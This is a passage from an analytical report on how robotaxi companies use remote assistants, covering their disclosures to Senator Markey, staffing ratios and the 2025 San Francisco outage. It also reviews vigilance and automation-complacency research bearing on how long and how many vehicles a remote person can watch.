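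The ADS then checks the advice against what its sensors currently detect, and may accept, delay or reject it. Waymo's letter links to a video in which a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the exchange is over, the assistant returns to a pool and waits for a request from another vehicle.

Companies also plan for requests that nobody answers. Aurora says its truck would carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. If Motional's assistants cannot resolve a problem remotely, the vehicle stays stopped and the company may send field staff.

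This procedure follows the industry's own definition. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of developers within SAE International, published the 2023 best practice on remote assistance, and Aurora says it led the work on the definitions. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, points out that the consortium lists remote monitoring as an activity separate from remote assistance.

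A company can therefore provide remote assistance, as the industry defines it, without anyone watching the road. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program, spending several days at one of its sites, and confirmed that its practices matched the AVSC document. The audit supports Waymo's claim that its assistants do not drive, but it is not evidence that they watch the road.

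### What "monitor" means at each company

Waymo told Markey that its assistants are not "passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles" to spot when they should intervene. It rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole journey, and repeated the point publicly the same day in *Advice, not control* (2026).

Tesla's operators monitor a queue of help requests rather than the vehicles. They cannot connect to a vehicle at will, because Tesla's software connects them only when it assigns them a case. This may be sensible for security and riders' privacy, but it also means that an operator who suspects a problem with a particular car cannot check on it. Nuro's letter refers once to assistants who "supervise vehicles", but the rest of it describes people who give limited input when a vehicle is uncertain.

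According to NHTSA's 2025 summary of Zoox's application, the company's TeleGuidance tacticians would "monitor the operation". While the attentiveness condition was in force, Zoox wrote in its reply to Markey that "TeleGuidance monitors the robotaxis in our fleet" and provides help on request. But it added that tacticians are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends them a request.

Two explanations could reconcile these statements. Software or a few supervisors may track the state of the fleet while individual tacticians wait for requests. Or tacticians may watch the cars, and Zoox meant only that they take no part in driving decisions until the ADS involves them. The first explanation fits the rest of the letter better. Zoox writes that the ADS notifies TeleGuidance only when it needs more input, and that tacticians do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision. Its two examples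 of their work, assessing a scene and suggesting a path, are both responses to a request.

Zoox does not mention tacticians ordering a car to stop, although the attentiveness condition required them to be prepared to do so. Markey had not asked about stop orders, so the omission may mean little. But Zoox also left out the duty to be attentive when it summarized its exemption for him as permission to use TeleGuidance "along with training and reporting requirements". Zoox's letter does not show that anyone followed the cars and noticed trouble unprompted, which NHTSA may have wanted. If NHTSA wanted only someone alert enough to answer, the arrangement Zoox described would meet that part of the condition.

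The equipment also limits what an assistant could notice. Zoox's tool lets tacticians see and hear what the ADS detects and shows them the ADS's next planned action. Motional's assistants have access to the exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin, so they could not notice a rider in distress. They can direct a vehicle to stop in limited circumstances, such as at an emergency scene. May Mobility says its assistants cannot override the vehicle.

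Some companies monitor their own operations closely. Zoox tracks its tacticians' workload in real time and, if necessary, adds staff, moves work to another center or reduces the number of available cars. Motional monitors its connections to vehicles. This monitoring can reveal an overloaded team or a broken connection, but not a car heading toward a flooded street.

### How many vehicles does each assistant cover?

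Waymo was the only company to give figures for both its staff on duty and its fleet. It has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 for each assistant.

That overstates the number on the road, since some vehicles are always charging, being cleaned or waiting in a depot. Waymo's mileage allows a better estimate. Its cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Assuming they average 15 to 20 miles per hour in traffic, about 1,200 to 1,600 are driving at a typical moment, or 17 to 23 per assistant. The figure would differ at rush hour, and the 70 assistants include an Event Response Team that handles collisions, police and towing, so fewer people are free for ordinary requests.

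Even at the lower estimate, it is implausible that these assistants could follow every car closely. To match China's guidance of one remote safety officer for every three vehicles, Waymo would need about 400 to 530 people on duty, six to eight times as many as it has.

Seventy assistants may be plenty for answering requests. Waymo forecasts requests by city, time of day and expected trips, and says that requests per mile have fallen as the ADS has improved. But a forecast based on ordinary days can be far too low when many cars need help for the same reason.

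On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases they request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer. From about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded the usual volume, and assistants answered more slowly. Some cars stood at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service about 55 minutes later.

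In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer among the 829 vehicles operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Not all the stops involved dark traffic signals. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move by hand.

The outage complicates the companies' claim that their vehicles do not depend on assistants. The cars could wait on their own, but some would not cross a dark intersection without a person's help. The outage also shows that a request queue can reveal a problem late. Some signals had gone dark by noon, but the queue did not swell until about five hours later. Somebody watching conditions across the city might have prepared for the surge earlier. Waymo chose to automate that work by adding alerts for sudden increases in requests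 about dead signals and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars inside it need less help.

### Keeping the assistants alert

The companies have adopted very different working arrangements, at least as far as they were willing to describe them.

| Company | Shifts and breaks | Fatigue and distraction | Drug and alcohol tests | Recording and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, 3 or 4 days a week; lunch and other breaks away from the desk | Fatigue training and leave; limits on personal devices and irrelevant conversation | At hiring and on suspicion | Records sessions and reviews them |
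| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes including lunch; a 10-minute break per 75 minutes worked | Questionnaire and manager's check before each shift; phones out of reach; no web browsing | Not described | Records screens during shifts; managers observe live |
| Motional | Not described | Supervisors on site | On signs of impairment | Logs interactions; measures time to connect and resolve |
| Nuro | Not described | Fatigue program, without details | Regular | Logs, monitors and audits interactions |
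| Tesla | About 7.5 hours of active work; two 15-minute breaks and lunch; at most 5 days in a row | Software meant to detect inattentiveness; operators may stop if fatigued | At hiring, at random, on suspicion and after accidents | Audits selected sessions weekly |
| Waymo | About 9 hours; assistants can log out for a break | No personal devices; program that assesses cognitive overload | At hiring, at random and on suspicion | Logs interactions; samples them for quality; coaches monthly |
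| Zoox | Regular breaks, lengths not given | Supervisors follow performance in real time | At hiring | Logs all inputs; tests and audits performance |

Aurora's 12-hour shift is much longer than a shift at May Mobility or Tesla, and some of its assistants work it overnight. How demanding the shift is depends on how many trucks each assistant supports and how often those trucks request help, neither of which Aurora disclosed. The company lets assistants report fatigue without retaliation and gives them time off for it, but this helps only if they recognize that they are tired and are willing to say so.

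May Mobility has the most specific rules. Its assistants get 80 minutes of breaks a day, including lunch, which leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work. Before each shift they state whether they are well rested and sober, and a manager judges whether they are fit to work. Managers also look for fatigue during the day and immediately remove anyone too tired to continue.

Waymo lets an assistant who feels tired log out, and the software sends the next request to somebody else. Because assistants are pooled, no particular car loses its assistant. Waymo also retrains every assistant twice a year and gives 45% of them a random drug and alcohol test every three months.

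Most of these measures deal with the conditions that make attention possible, such as sleep, sobriety and a quiet room, but a sober, rested person with no phone can still daydream. Only Tesla mentioned software to detect inattentiveness, and it did not explain what the software measures or how well it works.

The recordings are limited evidence of whether assistants watch the vehicles. Aurora starts recording when an assistant opens the assistance tool, and a log of inputs begins with the first input, so neither necessarily shows what an assistant was doing when no vehicle was requesting help. May Mobility's screen recordings cover whole shifts and could show more, though the company uses them for training and operational improvement.

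When remote assistants work only on request, a slow answer is one direct sign of inattention. Motional measures how long assistants take to connect and to resolve a request. Waymo measures handling time and correctness. Managers have no comparable measure for a person who watches video for hours without intervening.

However, speed targets are also risky. Koopman worries that an assistant might press "proceed" to avoid a reprimand when a timer is about to run out. Waymo partly offsets this pressure by immediately withdrawing an assistant's certification after a mistake and requiring retraining.

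### What the companies withheld

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its assistants help. Markey had asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip and the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo and May Mobility called this information confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question. Waymo also treats its ratio of assistants to vehicles as a trade secret, although it has published two numbers that can be used to calculate a rough ratio.

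The missing request frequency matters for judging attentiveness. The main risks are haste and overload if an assistant handles a request every minute, but with only two requests an hour, the assistant may have stopped paying attention by the time one arrives. NHTSA could already have calculated a rate for Zoox, because the 2025 letter required monthly reports of both unplanned remote inputs and miles driven.

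*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which Senator Edward J. Markey's office published on March 31, describes a "patchwork of safety practices" and no federal standards. Besides the refusal to disclose frequency, Markey's staff criticized Waymo for being the only company with assistants overseas. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driver's license but not a US one. Representative Carter had already asked the Transportation Department to investigate that arrangement, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

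Markey's staff also compared the delay in sending information between vehicles and assistants, and found one-way averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. They treated this range as a serious risk, which it would be for remote driving, but delay matters less when assistants only give advice on request. Waymo's overseas connection adds about two tenths of a second, round trip, to an exchange that takes seconds, and the assistant presumably spends most of that time looking and deciding. The staff acknowledged that no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

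The report's five main findings don't address whether anyone watches the vehicles or how long assistants work, although several companies had supplied that information. In a letter to NHTSA the same day, Markey (2026) called the industry "deeply opaque" and in urgent need of federal oversight. A bill he introduced in January would require companies to report miles traveled, unplanned stops and injuries, according to a later statement from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Based on that description, the data would reveal stranded cars but not the number of requests for help.

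Tesla had told Markey that its operators may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, as a last resort. In May 2026 the company stopped redacting the narratives in its crash reports, and by October the reports showed five low-speed crashes with a remote operator driving, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026).

### Why companies think watching is unnecessary

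The companies have a good case for not having remote assistants watch the vehicles. An ADS senses its surroundings continuously and can brake at once, whereas a remote person sees the scene slightly late, on a screen, and needs time to understand it. Waymo therefore leaves collision avoidance entirely to the ADS. A vehicle that needed a watcher would also become dangerous whenever the connection dropped or the watcher looked away, so the company would have to make it safe without one, and a watcher would then add little.

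Waymo reports that its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over their first 127 million fully autonomous miles than human drivers had in the same areas. Its remote assistants answered requests during those miles but did not watch the vehicles. The comparison shows that a fleet can be much safer than ordinary drivers without remote assistants watching it, but it cannot show whether watching would have prevented some of the remaining crashes.

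Answering requests may also suit people better than watching the vehicles. With each request, the assistant has a specific question to answer and soon learns whether there is another, whereas someone watching has to look for a problem that may not occur all day.

### When the answer itself is critical

Koopman objects to the industry's claim that remote assistants have no real responsibility for safety, though he does not argue that somebody must watch every car. The developers state in the AVSC document that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" like driving, and Aurora told Markey much the same.

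Koopman replies in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that an ADS with enough confidence in its own decision would not need a person's answer. Requesting one is useful only if it can change what the vehicle does, and in that case a careless answer can cause a crash. His examples include the color of a traffic light, whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus and, from his earlier article, whether it is safe to move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. Human drivers make such decisions as part of driving, and a wrong decision can still cause harm when the person making it is not steering the vehicle.

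The companies answer that the ADS checks all advice and ignores anything unsafe. That is convincing for a suggested path, because the sensors can detect a cyclist about to enter it, but much less so when the ADS has requested a fact it could not establish itself. If a remote assistant gives the wrong answer about whether a light is red, the ADS may have little basis for rejecting it. Waymo cars have acted on wrong answers at least twice, once at a red light and once beside a stopped school bus.

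Waymo's better defense is that remote assistants' answers rarely matter, because its cars often send requests as a precaution and usually resolve the question before anyone replies. This could well be true, but Waymo declined to give Markey the figure that would settle it, the share of sessions in which human input changed the driving plan.

Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggesting that a Waymo car might count as only partly automated during the few tens of seconds when it seeks help. That overstates the assistant's role, because the ADS still does all the steering and braking. But Koopman's main point does not depend on calling the assistant a driver. He would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible when its vehicle accepts bad advice, and he warns against a system in which a company can blame an employee for a design failure.

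He also separates several jobs that the word "assistant" covers. A supervisor must notice trouble unprompted and intervene. A decider responds to requests from the vehicle. Someone on standby has no current task but must stay alert enough to take one up in time. The stricter reading of the attentiveness condition describes a supervisor, but most companies employ people who alternate between standing by and deciding.

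Vehicles that get help only on request therefore still need human attention. Nobody may notice a danger that the vehicle fails to recognize, such as the heavy smoke that led to Zoox's July 2026 recall. An assistant who has had nothing to do for half an hour may also have only seconds to judge correctly whether a light is red.

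## How long can a person stay attentive to a system that rarely fails?

In the best-known experiment on sustained attention, people began to miss noticeably more signals after watching for about half an hour. But attention can fail within minutes or last much longer, depending on how conspicuous the signal is, how often it appears, what else the person has to do and what happens to someone who raises a false alarm. Researchers have only begun to study people who supervise automated vehicles remotely, so most of the evidence comes from simulated radar, cockpits and drones.

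### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long a shift airborne radar operators should work. He designed a test about as monotonous as their job, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white dial in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Shalev puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts it at about 12 per half-hour, so only one movement in every 100 to 150 was a signal.

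The longer people watch for rare signals, the fewer they detect or the more slowly they respond, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes, then more slowly. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. Participants in all three missed some signals even at the start. In one laboratory, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other.

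Mackworth also tried several ways of keeping people alert. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored their performance completely. Participants who had to listen for a telephone message while they watched did worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message came an hour into the watch and encouraged them to try harder. Mackworth told others to be on high alert and expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, but this made no difference.

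The attentiveness condition is an advance instruction to be alert, so it resembles the briefing more than the telephone call. Mackworth's results suggest that such an instruction has little effect unless something renews it during the shift.

### Automation that usually works

Mackworth's participants did all the watching themselves. In a robotaxi fleet, the ADS also monitors the road and nearly always detects a problem first. This adds a second difficulty, automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, usually because it has worked well.

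In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) asked 24 adults to do three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator: keep a moving target centered with a joystick, manage the fuel in several tanks, and supervise an automated system that monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every 10-minute block. The automation corrected most of these faults, but when it missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to notice and press a key.

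For one group, the automation was equally reliable in every block. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels every 10 minutes. The group with variable automation soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the automation missed, while the group with constant automation continued to catch only a small share. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

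Whether the constant automation was good or mediocre made no significant difference, although the subgroups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People appear to have monitored the automation poorly because it was predictable. The researchers proposed that people form an early opinion of a machine and stop questioning it when it keeps behaving the same way. A robotaxi that drives well every day gives its watcher the same kind of experience. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem with automation that was at least 99% reliable, but they did not test this.

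*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind, with 40 participants in all. The gap between the groups with constant and varying automation reliability emerged after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to monitor, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise concludes that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

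An assistant who talks to an anxious rider while supposed to be watching other cars is therefore in the riskier position. Someone who only watches should do better, but the single-task result offers limited reassurance, because automation that misses 2 faults in 16 gives people something to catch every few minutes. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested a case closer to a good robotaxi, in which the automation failed only once in a session. People were more likely to miss the failure when it came late in the session.

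### What exactly gets worse?

A watcher can miss a signal because they could not tell it from the background, because they noticed something odd but decided not to act, or because their attention had wandered. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but the percentage of signals caught does not distinguish between them.

Signal detection theory separates the first two. Suppose every scene gives the watcher an impression of danger, which varies by chance. Ordinary scenes produce a bell curve of impressions, and dangerous scenes produce a second one higher on the same scale. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the watcher's sensitivity, written d′. The watcher's criterion is the level of apparent danger at which he or she acts. Sensitivity depends on factors like eyesight, skill and the quality of the display, while the criterion reflects willingness to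 act on a doubtful impression.

If a watcher with a d′ of 2.5 sets the criterion 1.645 standard deviations above the average ordinary scene, 5% of ordinary scenes cause false alarms. That criterion is 0.855 standard deviations below the average dangerous scene, so the watcher catches about 80% of the dangers. If the watcher becomes stricter and accepts false alarms on only 0.5% of ordinary scenes, the criterion rises to 2.576 standard deviations above the average ordinary scene, which is slightly above the average dangerous scene. The watcher then catches about 47% of the dangers, although their perception hasn't changed.

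When signals are rare, most alarms will be false, which pushes people toward the stricter criterion. If 10 of 10,000 scenes are dangerous, a watcher using the looser criterion catches 8 of them and orders about 500 needless stops, while a watcher using the stricter one catches about 5 and orders 50. Since a car that stops in traffic can itself cause trouble, a manager might well consider the stricter watcher the better employee.

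The theory also gives the best criterion for any combination of odds and costs. Measured from the average ordinary scene, it is

d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β is the odds against danger, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. Here the odds are 999 to 1. If both mistakes cost the same, the best criterion is 4.0 standard deviations, and a watcher who adopts it catches fewer than 7% of the dangers. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the criterion drops to 2.2. The watcher then catches about 63% of the dangers and orders about 150 needless stops. A company influences this setting whether it means to or not. If managers question every unnecessary stop but seldom learn of a missed danger, they are training their staff to miss more.

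In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. They varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were rarer, people missed a greater share of them and also raised fewer false alarms, as happens when people require stronger evidence before reporting something.

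Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in 2005 when people searched cluttered images, a task somewhat like screening baggage. Participants missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. Part of that increase came from people giving up the search sooner.

A stricter criterion can also explain some of the decline over time. People who start a watch usually expect more signals than they will get. As they learn the true rate, they make fewer reports, including fewer correct ones. A. Craig reanalyzed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this account. Because the adjustment is reasonable from the watcher's point of view, it is hard to remove by asking for more effort.

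Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity also falls. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time to a change in the criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In 1979, Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher must compare each with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues analyzed 138 experimental conditions and found the loss to be much more widespread.

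Thomson and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2016. Watchers in most modern experiments raise almost no false alarms, so when they become stricter about reporting a signal, their correct detections fall but their false alarms cannot fall much further. The standard formulas then show a loss of sensitivity that did not occur. To test this, the researchers asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals and included the names of some animals without four legs to tempt them into false alarms. The apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared when the researchers analyzed only the responses to these similar words. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier evidence, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with the critics.

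More recent work points to the third cause, lapses, in which the person does not respond at all. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses in the same data. The following year, another team applied their method to a large existing dataset and found that lapses explained what had looked like a loss of sensitivity. Of the three causes, the stricter criterion has the most consistent support. For a remote assistant, lapses may be the most worrying, because someone whose mind is elsewhere can miss even an obvious danger. A clearer display would help with poor sensitivity, and different incentives would help with an overly strict criterion, but neither would do much for an assistant who is not paying attention.

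### Why attention fades

Psychologists have proposed at least a dozen theories of the vigilance decrement. Three families of explanation matter most for designing the job.

On the first view, associated with Joel Warm, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the person can replenish them. On the second, watching is too easy, so the person becomes under-aroused, responds mechanically and starts to daydream. On the third, the person's mental capacity stays the same but their control over it weakens, so more of it drifts to other thoughts.

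| Explanation | Breaks | Harder watching | A second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Rest should restore performance | Faster decline | Faster decline |
| Underload and mind-wandering | Any change of activity should help | Slower decline, if the work becomes more engaging | Could help by keeping the person occupied |
| Failing control of attention | Even a brief interruption should help, if it reminds the person of the goal | Faster decline, because the task leaves less capacity to spare | Could displace daydreams, but could also draw attention from the signals |

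Mackworth's half-hour break is compatible with all three explanations. His telephone message is harder to reconcile with depletion, because it sharply improved performance without giving anyone a rest. H. M. Jenkins found in 1958 that a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses. That also looks more like renewed attention than recovery from exhaustion, though a supporter of depletion could argue that short rests add up.

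Other findings support the depletion explanation. See and colleagues found that more demanding tasks produced a larger loss of sensitivity, the opposite of what we would expect if people were simply bored. In Mackworth's experiment, listening for the telephone made people worse at watching the clock.

Physiological measurements support the underload theory in at least some settings. Pattyn and colleagues recorded heart and breathing signals during a task they had designed to test underload against overload, and found declining activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, which describes this experiment, adds that air traffic controllers can disengage when they have too little to do and lose precision when they have too much.

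*The vigilance decrement* probably reaches the best conclusion, that several of these processes operate at once and their importance varies with the task. Breaks are the safest recommendation because all three theories support them, but their timing is less certain. May Mobility allows a break for every 75 minutes worked. Mackworth's participants were already performing worse well before that point, though answering requests is more varied than watching for skips.

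### Is the decline a product of dull experiments?

Peter Hancock, a human factors psychologist, argued in 2013 that researchers had partly created the problem they study. People can concentrate for hours on a film or chess game they chose. In a vigilance experiment, the researcher chooses the task, sets its pace and forbids the participant to do anything else. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) summarizes Hancock's argument as being that typical laboratory displays cause boredom and a loss of personal agency, and that real workplaces need not have these features.

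Warm and his colleagues held instead that automation increasingly turns operators into supervisors, which makes a vigilance decrement more likely however good the display is. Wohleber notes that drone missions are often monotonous enough to leave operators tired and bored, and cites a 2005 study by Gunn, Warm and others that found a vigilance decrement in a simulated drone task.

Animal experiments provide some evidence against Hancock's argument. Jumping spiders detected 57% of targets at the start of a watch of about 12 minutes and 40% at the end, while people given a comparable task fell from about 80% to 70%. Aging rats decline too. Resentment of imposed work is unlikely to explain a spider's lapses, but an experimenter imposed these tasks as well, so the results do not completely refute Hancock's argument.

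The dispute matters less for remote assistants than it first appears, because neither theory gives much reason to expect steady attention from somebody who spends eight hours looking at uneventful video. The job has the features that Hancock blames: a company assigns the watching, and an assistant may have nothing to decide for most of a shift if the cars drive without trouble. If Hancock is right, a company could redesign the job to give assistants more choice and more to do, but redesign would help less if Warm is right.

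### Four hours with drones that seldom need help

Most vigilance experiments last an hour or two, with signals every few minutes. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) came closer to a remote supervisor's working day. Participants spent four hours with a simulation of several unmanned vehicles that largely managed themselves. The system needed human input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition. Each participant monitored four drones and defined areas for them to search, according to PsyPost's *Driving drones can be a drag*.

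Participants were distracted almost half the time, and they became less able to keep their attention on the task over the session. The best performer attended to the system, alone or along with something else, for most of the four hours. The second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the experiment. This person repeatedly switched attention away and back, often enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

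Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching attention efficiently. That is encouraging for on-request assistance, in which an assistant can look away between requests without missing one, provided the alert is hard to ignore. It is less encouraging for a company that relies on continuous watching, because the researchers measured reactions to events that the system generated. A car that fails to detect smoke or floodwater generates no event, so a person who looks away for several minutes could miss the whole episode.

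Most of the study's top performers would have breached the attentiveness condition if "at all times" were read literally, even though they did the job well. A regulator could reasonably prefer a worker who takes frequent short mental breaks to one who tries to stare at the screen without pause and fails. But the experiment did not establish how long or how frequent such breaks should be, and Cummings and colleagues listed this as a question for future work.

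### Watching vehicles from a distance

*Attune* (2026), a paper about a tool for studying operators' attention, reports that people who supervise sidewalk delivery robots and similar machines spend long periods immersed in camera feeds. Some monitor continuously, while others respond to alerts.

*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on remote vehicle operation, disputes the assumption that a remote person can easily replace a safety driver in the vehicle. The remote person may see the scene late, has to divide attention, and is likely to have poorer situation awareness, meaning a weaker grasp of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. Bogg and colleagues expect heavier workloads and less capacity to intervene in time. Boredom is therefore only part of the problem, since one shift can contain both long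 stretches of monotony and short periods of overload.

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, two of the same researchers, Bogg and Birrell (2026), gave remote operators an interface that showed how likely each automated vehicle was to need help. A visual alert reduced the number of unnecessary interventions. In signal detection terms, this could mean that the operators became better at telling good reasons to intervene from bad ones, or merely that they became more reluctant to intervene. Either change would lower the number of unnecessary interventions, so telling them apart would also require knowing how many necessary interventions the operators missed.

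There is even less direct evidence on fatigue. *NAVI Research Poster* (2025), which describes an Iowa State University project on robotaxi operators, distinguishes passive fatigue from active fatigue. Passive fatigue comes from having too little to do, and active fatigue from having too much. The poster also notes that researchers have studied queues and people well, but not how queues affect people. This gap matters because most robotaxi companies assign work through a queue. The project's pilot data came from two participants.

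*Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (2025) followed eight operators of automated shuttles. Over two months, 27% of their shifts came after less than six hours of sleep. The operators worked on board rather than remotely, and eight people are too few to represent an industry, but the finding is a reminder that some people are already tired when a shift begins. Lack of sleep speeds up the vigilance decrement, so limiting time at the screen would not be enough alone. The *Final Report* on remote operation from SAFER, a Swedish research center for traffic safety, also treats passive monitoring as a problem and warns that an operator's state can impair critical decisions.

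### Why better automation makes the job harder

An assistant who notices a danger also has to know what to do about it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about cockpits and industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this difficult. She observed that designers often automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. These include watching the automation and taking over when it fails, which may be harder than the original job.

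Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. A designer can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails. When the automation makes decisions faster than a person can, or takes more information into account, the person cannot check each decision as the system makes it and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

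She also argued that people lose skills they do not practice. Early supervisors of automated plants had controlled the same processes by hand, so they knew how a plant behaved and could tell when something was wrong. Their successors would learn the job by watching a machine do it. Someone who takes over suddenly must also first work out the current state of the process, which a person already controlling it would know. These arguments lead to her best-known irony, that the most reliable systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

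Later experiments support much of this argument. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports that people can be slower or less accurate when they resume control after a failure than when they have done the task by hand throughout. It also describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which people's workload fell and routine performance improved as automation took on more of the work, but their situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

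*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes this difficulty as the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which a supervisor may have trouble finding the cause of an automation failure and choosing the right response.

Remote assistants avoid part of this problem because the ADS continues to steer and brake, and ordering a stop takes much less physical skill than landing a plane. But assistants still need to recognize trouble that the ADS has missed and judge whether stopping would make things better or worse. Answering requests gives them little practice at this because the vehicle has already detected something unusual. An assistant could answer thousands of requests in a year without ever ordering an unprompted stop.

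One way to counter the decline is to hand the work back to people occasionally. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that shifting tasks between the person and the automation improved people's monitoring, whether a model or the person's own performance determined the timing. A robotaxi company cannot reasonably hand over the driving of an occupied car for practice, but it could have remote assistants use a simulator or recorded incidents to practice stopping a car without being prompted.

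### From the laboratory to trained staff

These experiments probably exaggerate the problem in one respect. Mackworth's skip was over in a second, so anyone who blinked at the wrong moment missed it. A flooded street or a distressed passenger remains visible for much longer. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when the signal lasts. An assistant might therefore notice most slow-developing problems eventually, but not necessarily soon enough, for example before a car reaches the floodwater.

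In other respects, the job is harder than the laboratory task. Mackworth gave his participants 24 to 36 signals an hour. A person watching a mature robotaxi fleet might go for days without seeing a danger that the vehicles have missed, which should make the watcher's criterion for responding stricter and complacency worse. Feedback reduces or eliminates the vigilance decrement in experiments, but a watcher gets hardly any when there is nothing to catch. A near miss that the watcher overlooks may also go undiscovered.

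Training helps with some of this. Practice from one day to the next can improve sensitivity, increasing correct detections and reducing false ones. Trained staff also have more at stake than volunteers do. But complacency persists in experts, and Mackworth's briefing about a danger zone failed even though his participants fully understood their task. In 1977, John Swets reviewed about 30 applications of signal detection theory to vigilance, about half of them from industry. Across all of them, the consistent effect of time was a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, so the tendency is not confined to students in laboratories.

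The tendency therefore carries over to trained staff much better than the numbers do. No one can derive a maximum shift for a remote assistant from experiments with a clock that skips about every two minutes, or with a flight simulator whose automation misses at least one fault in eight. A regulator who wanted a time limit would need to test trained assistants on their actual screens, over whole shifts, with staged dangers rare enough to be realistic. Such tests would be slow and expensive because each person would face only a few staged dangers.

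## How many vehicles can one person be ready to stop?

A person who has to notice trouble without being alerted can probably watch about five vehicles, and will often intervene in time only if the trouble stays visible for half a minute or more. A remote person will usually be too late to prevent a collision that develops in two or three seconds, even when watching only one vehicle. Someone who only answers requests can support many more vehicles. The number depends on how often the vehicles request help, how long each request takes and how many requests arrive together.

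### The steps of a remote stop

Suppose a robotaxi is traveling at 25 miles per hour, or about 37 feet per second, toward a street where a building is on fire. The ADS has not recognized the danger, so a remote assistant has to notice it and order the vehicle to stop.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The video reaches the assistant's screen | 0.15 to 0.3 seconds | Company figures and road tests |
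| The assistant looks at the right vehicle | 0 to 27 seconds | Ten vehicles, three seconds per look |
| The assistant understands the scene and decides | 2 seconds if already following the vehicle, 7 or more if not | Assumed reaction time; laboratory experiment |
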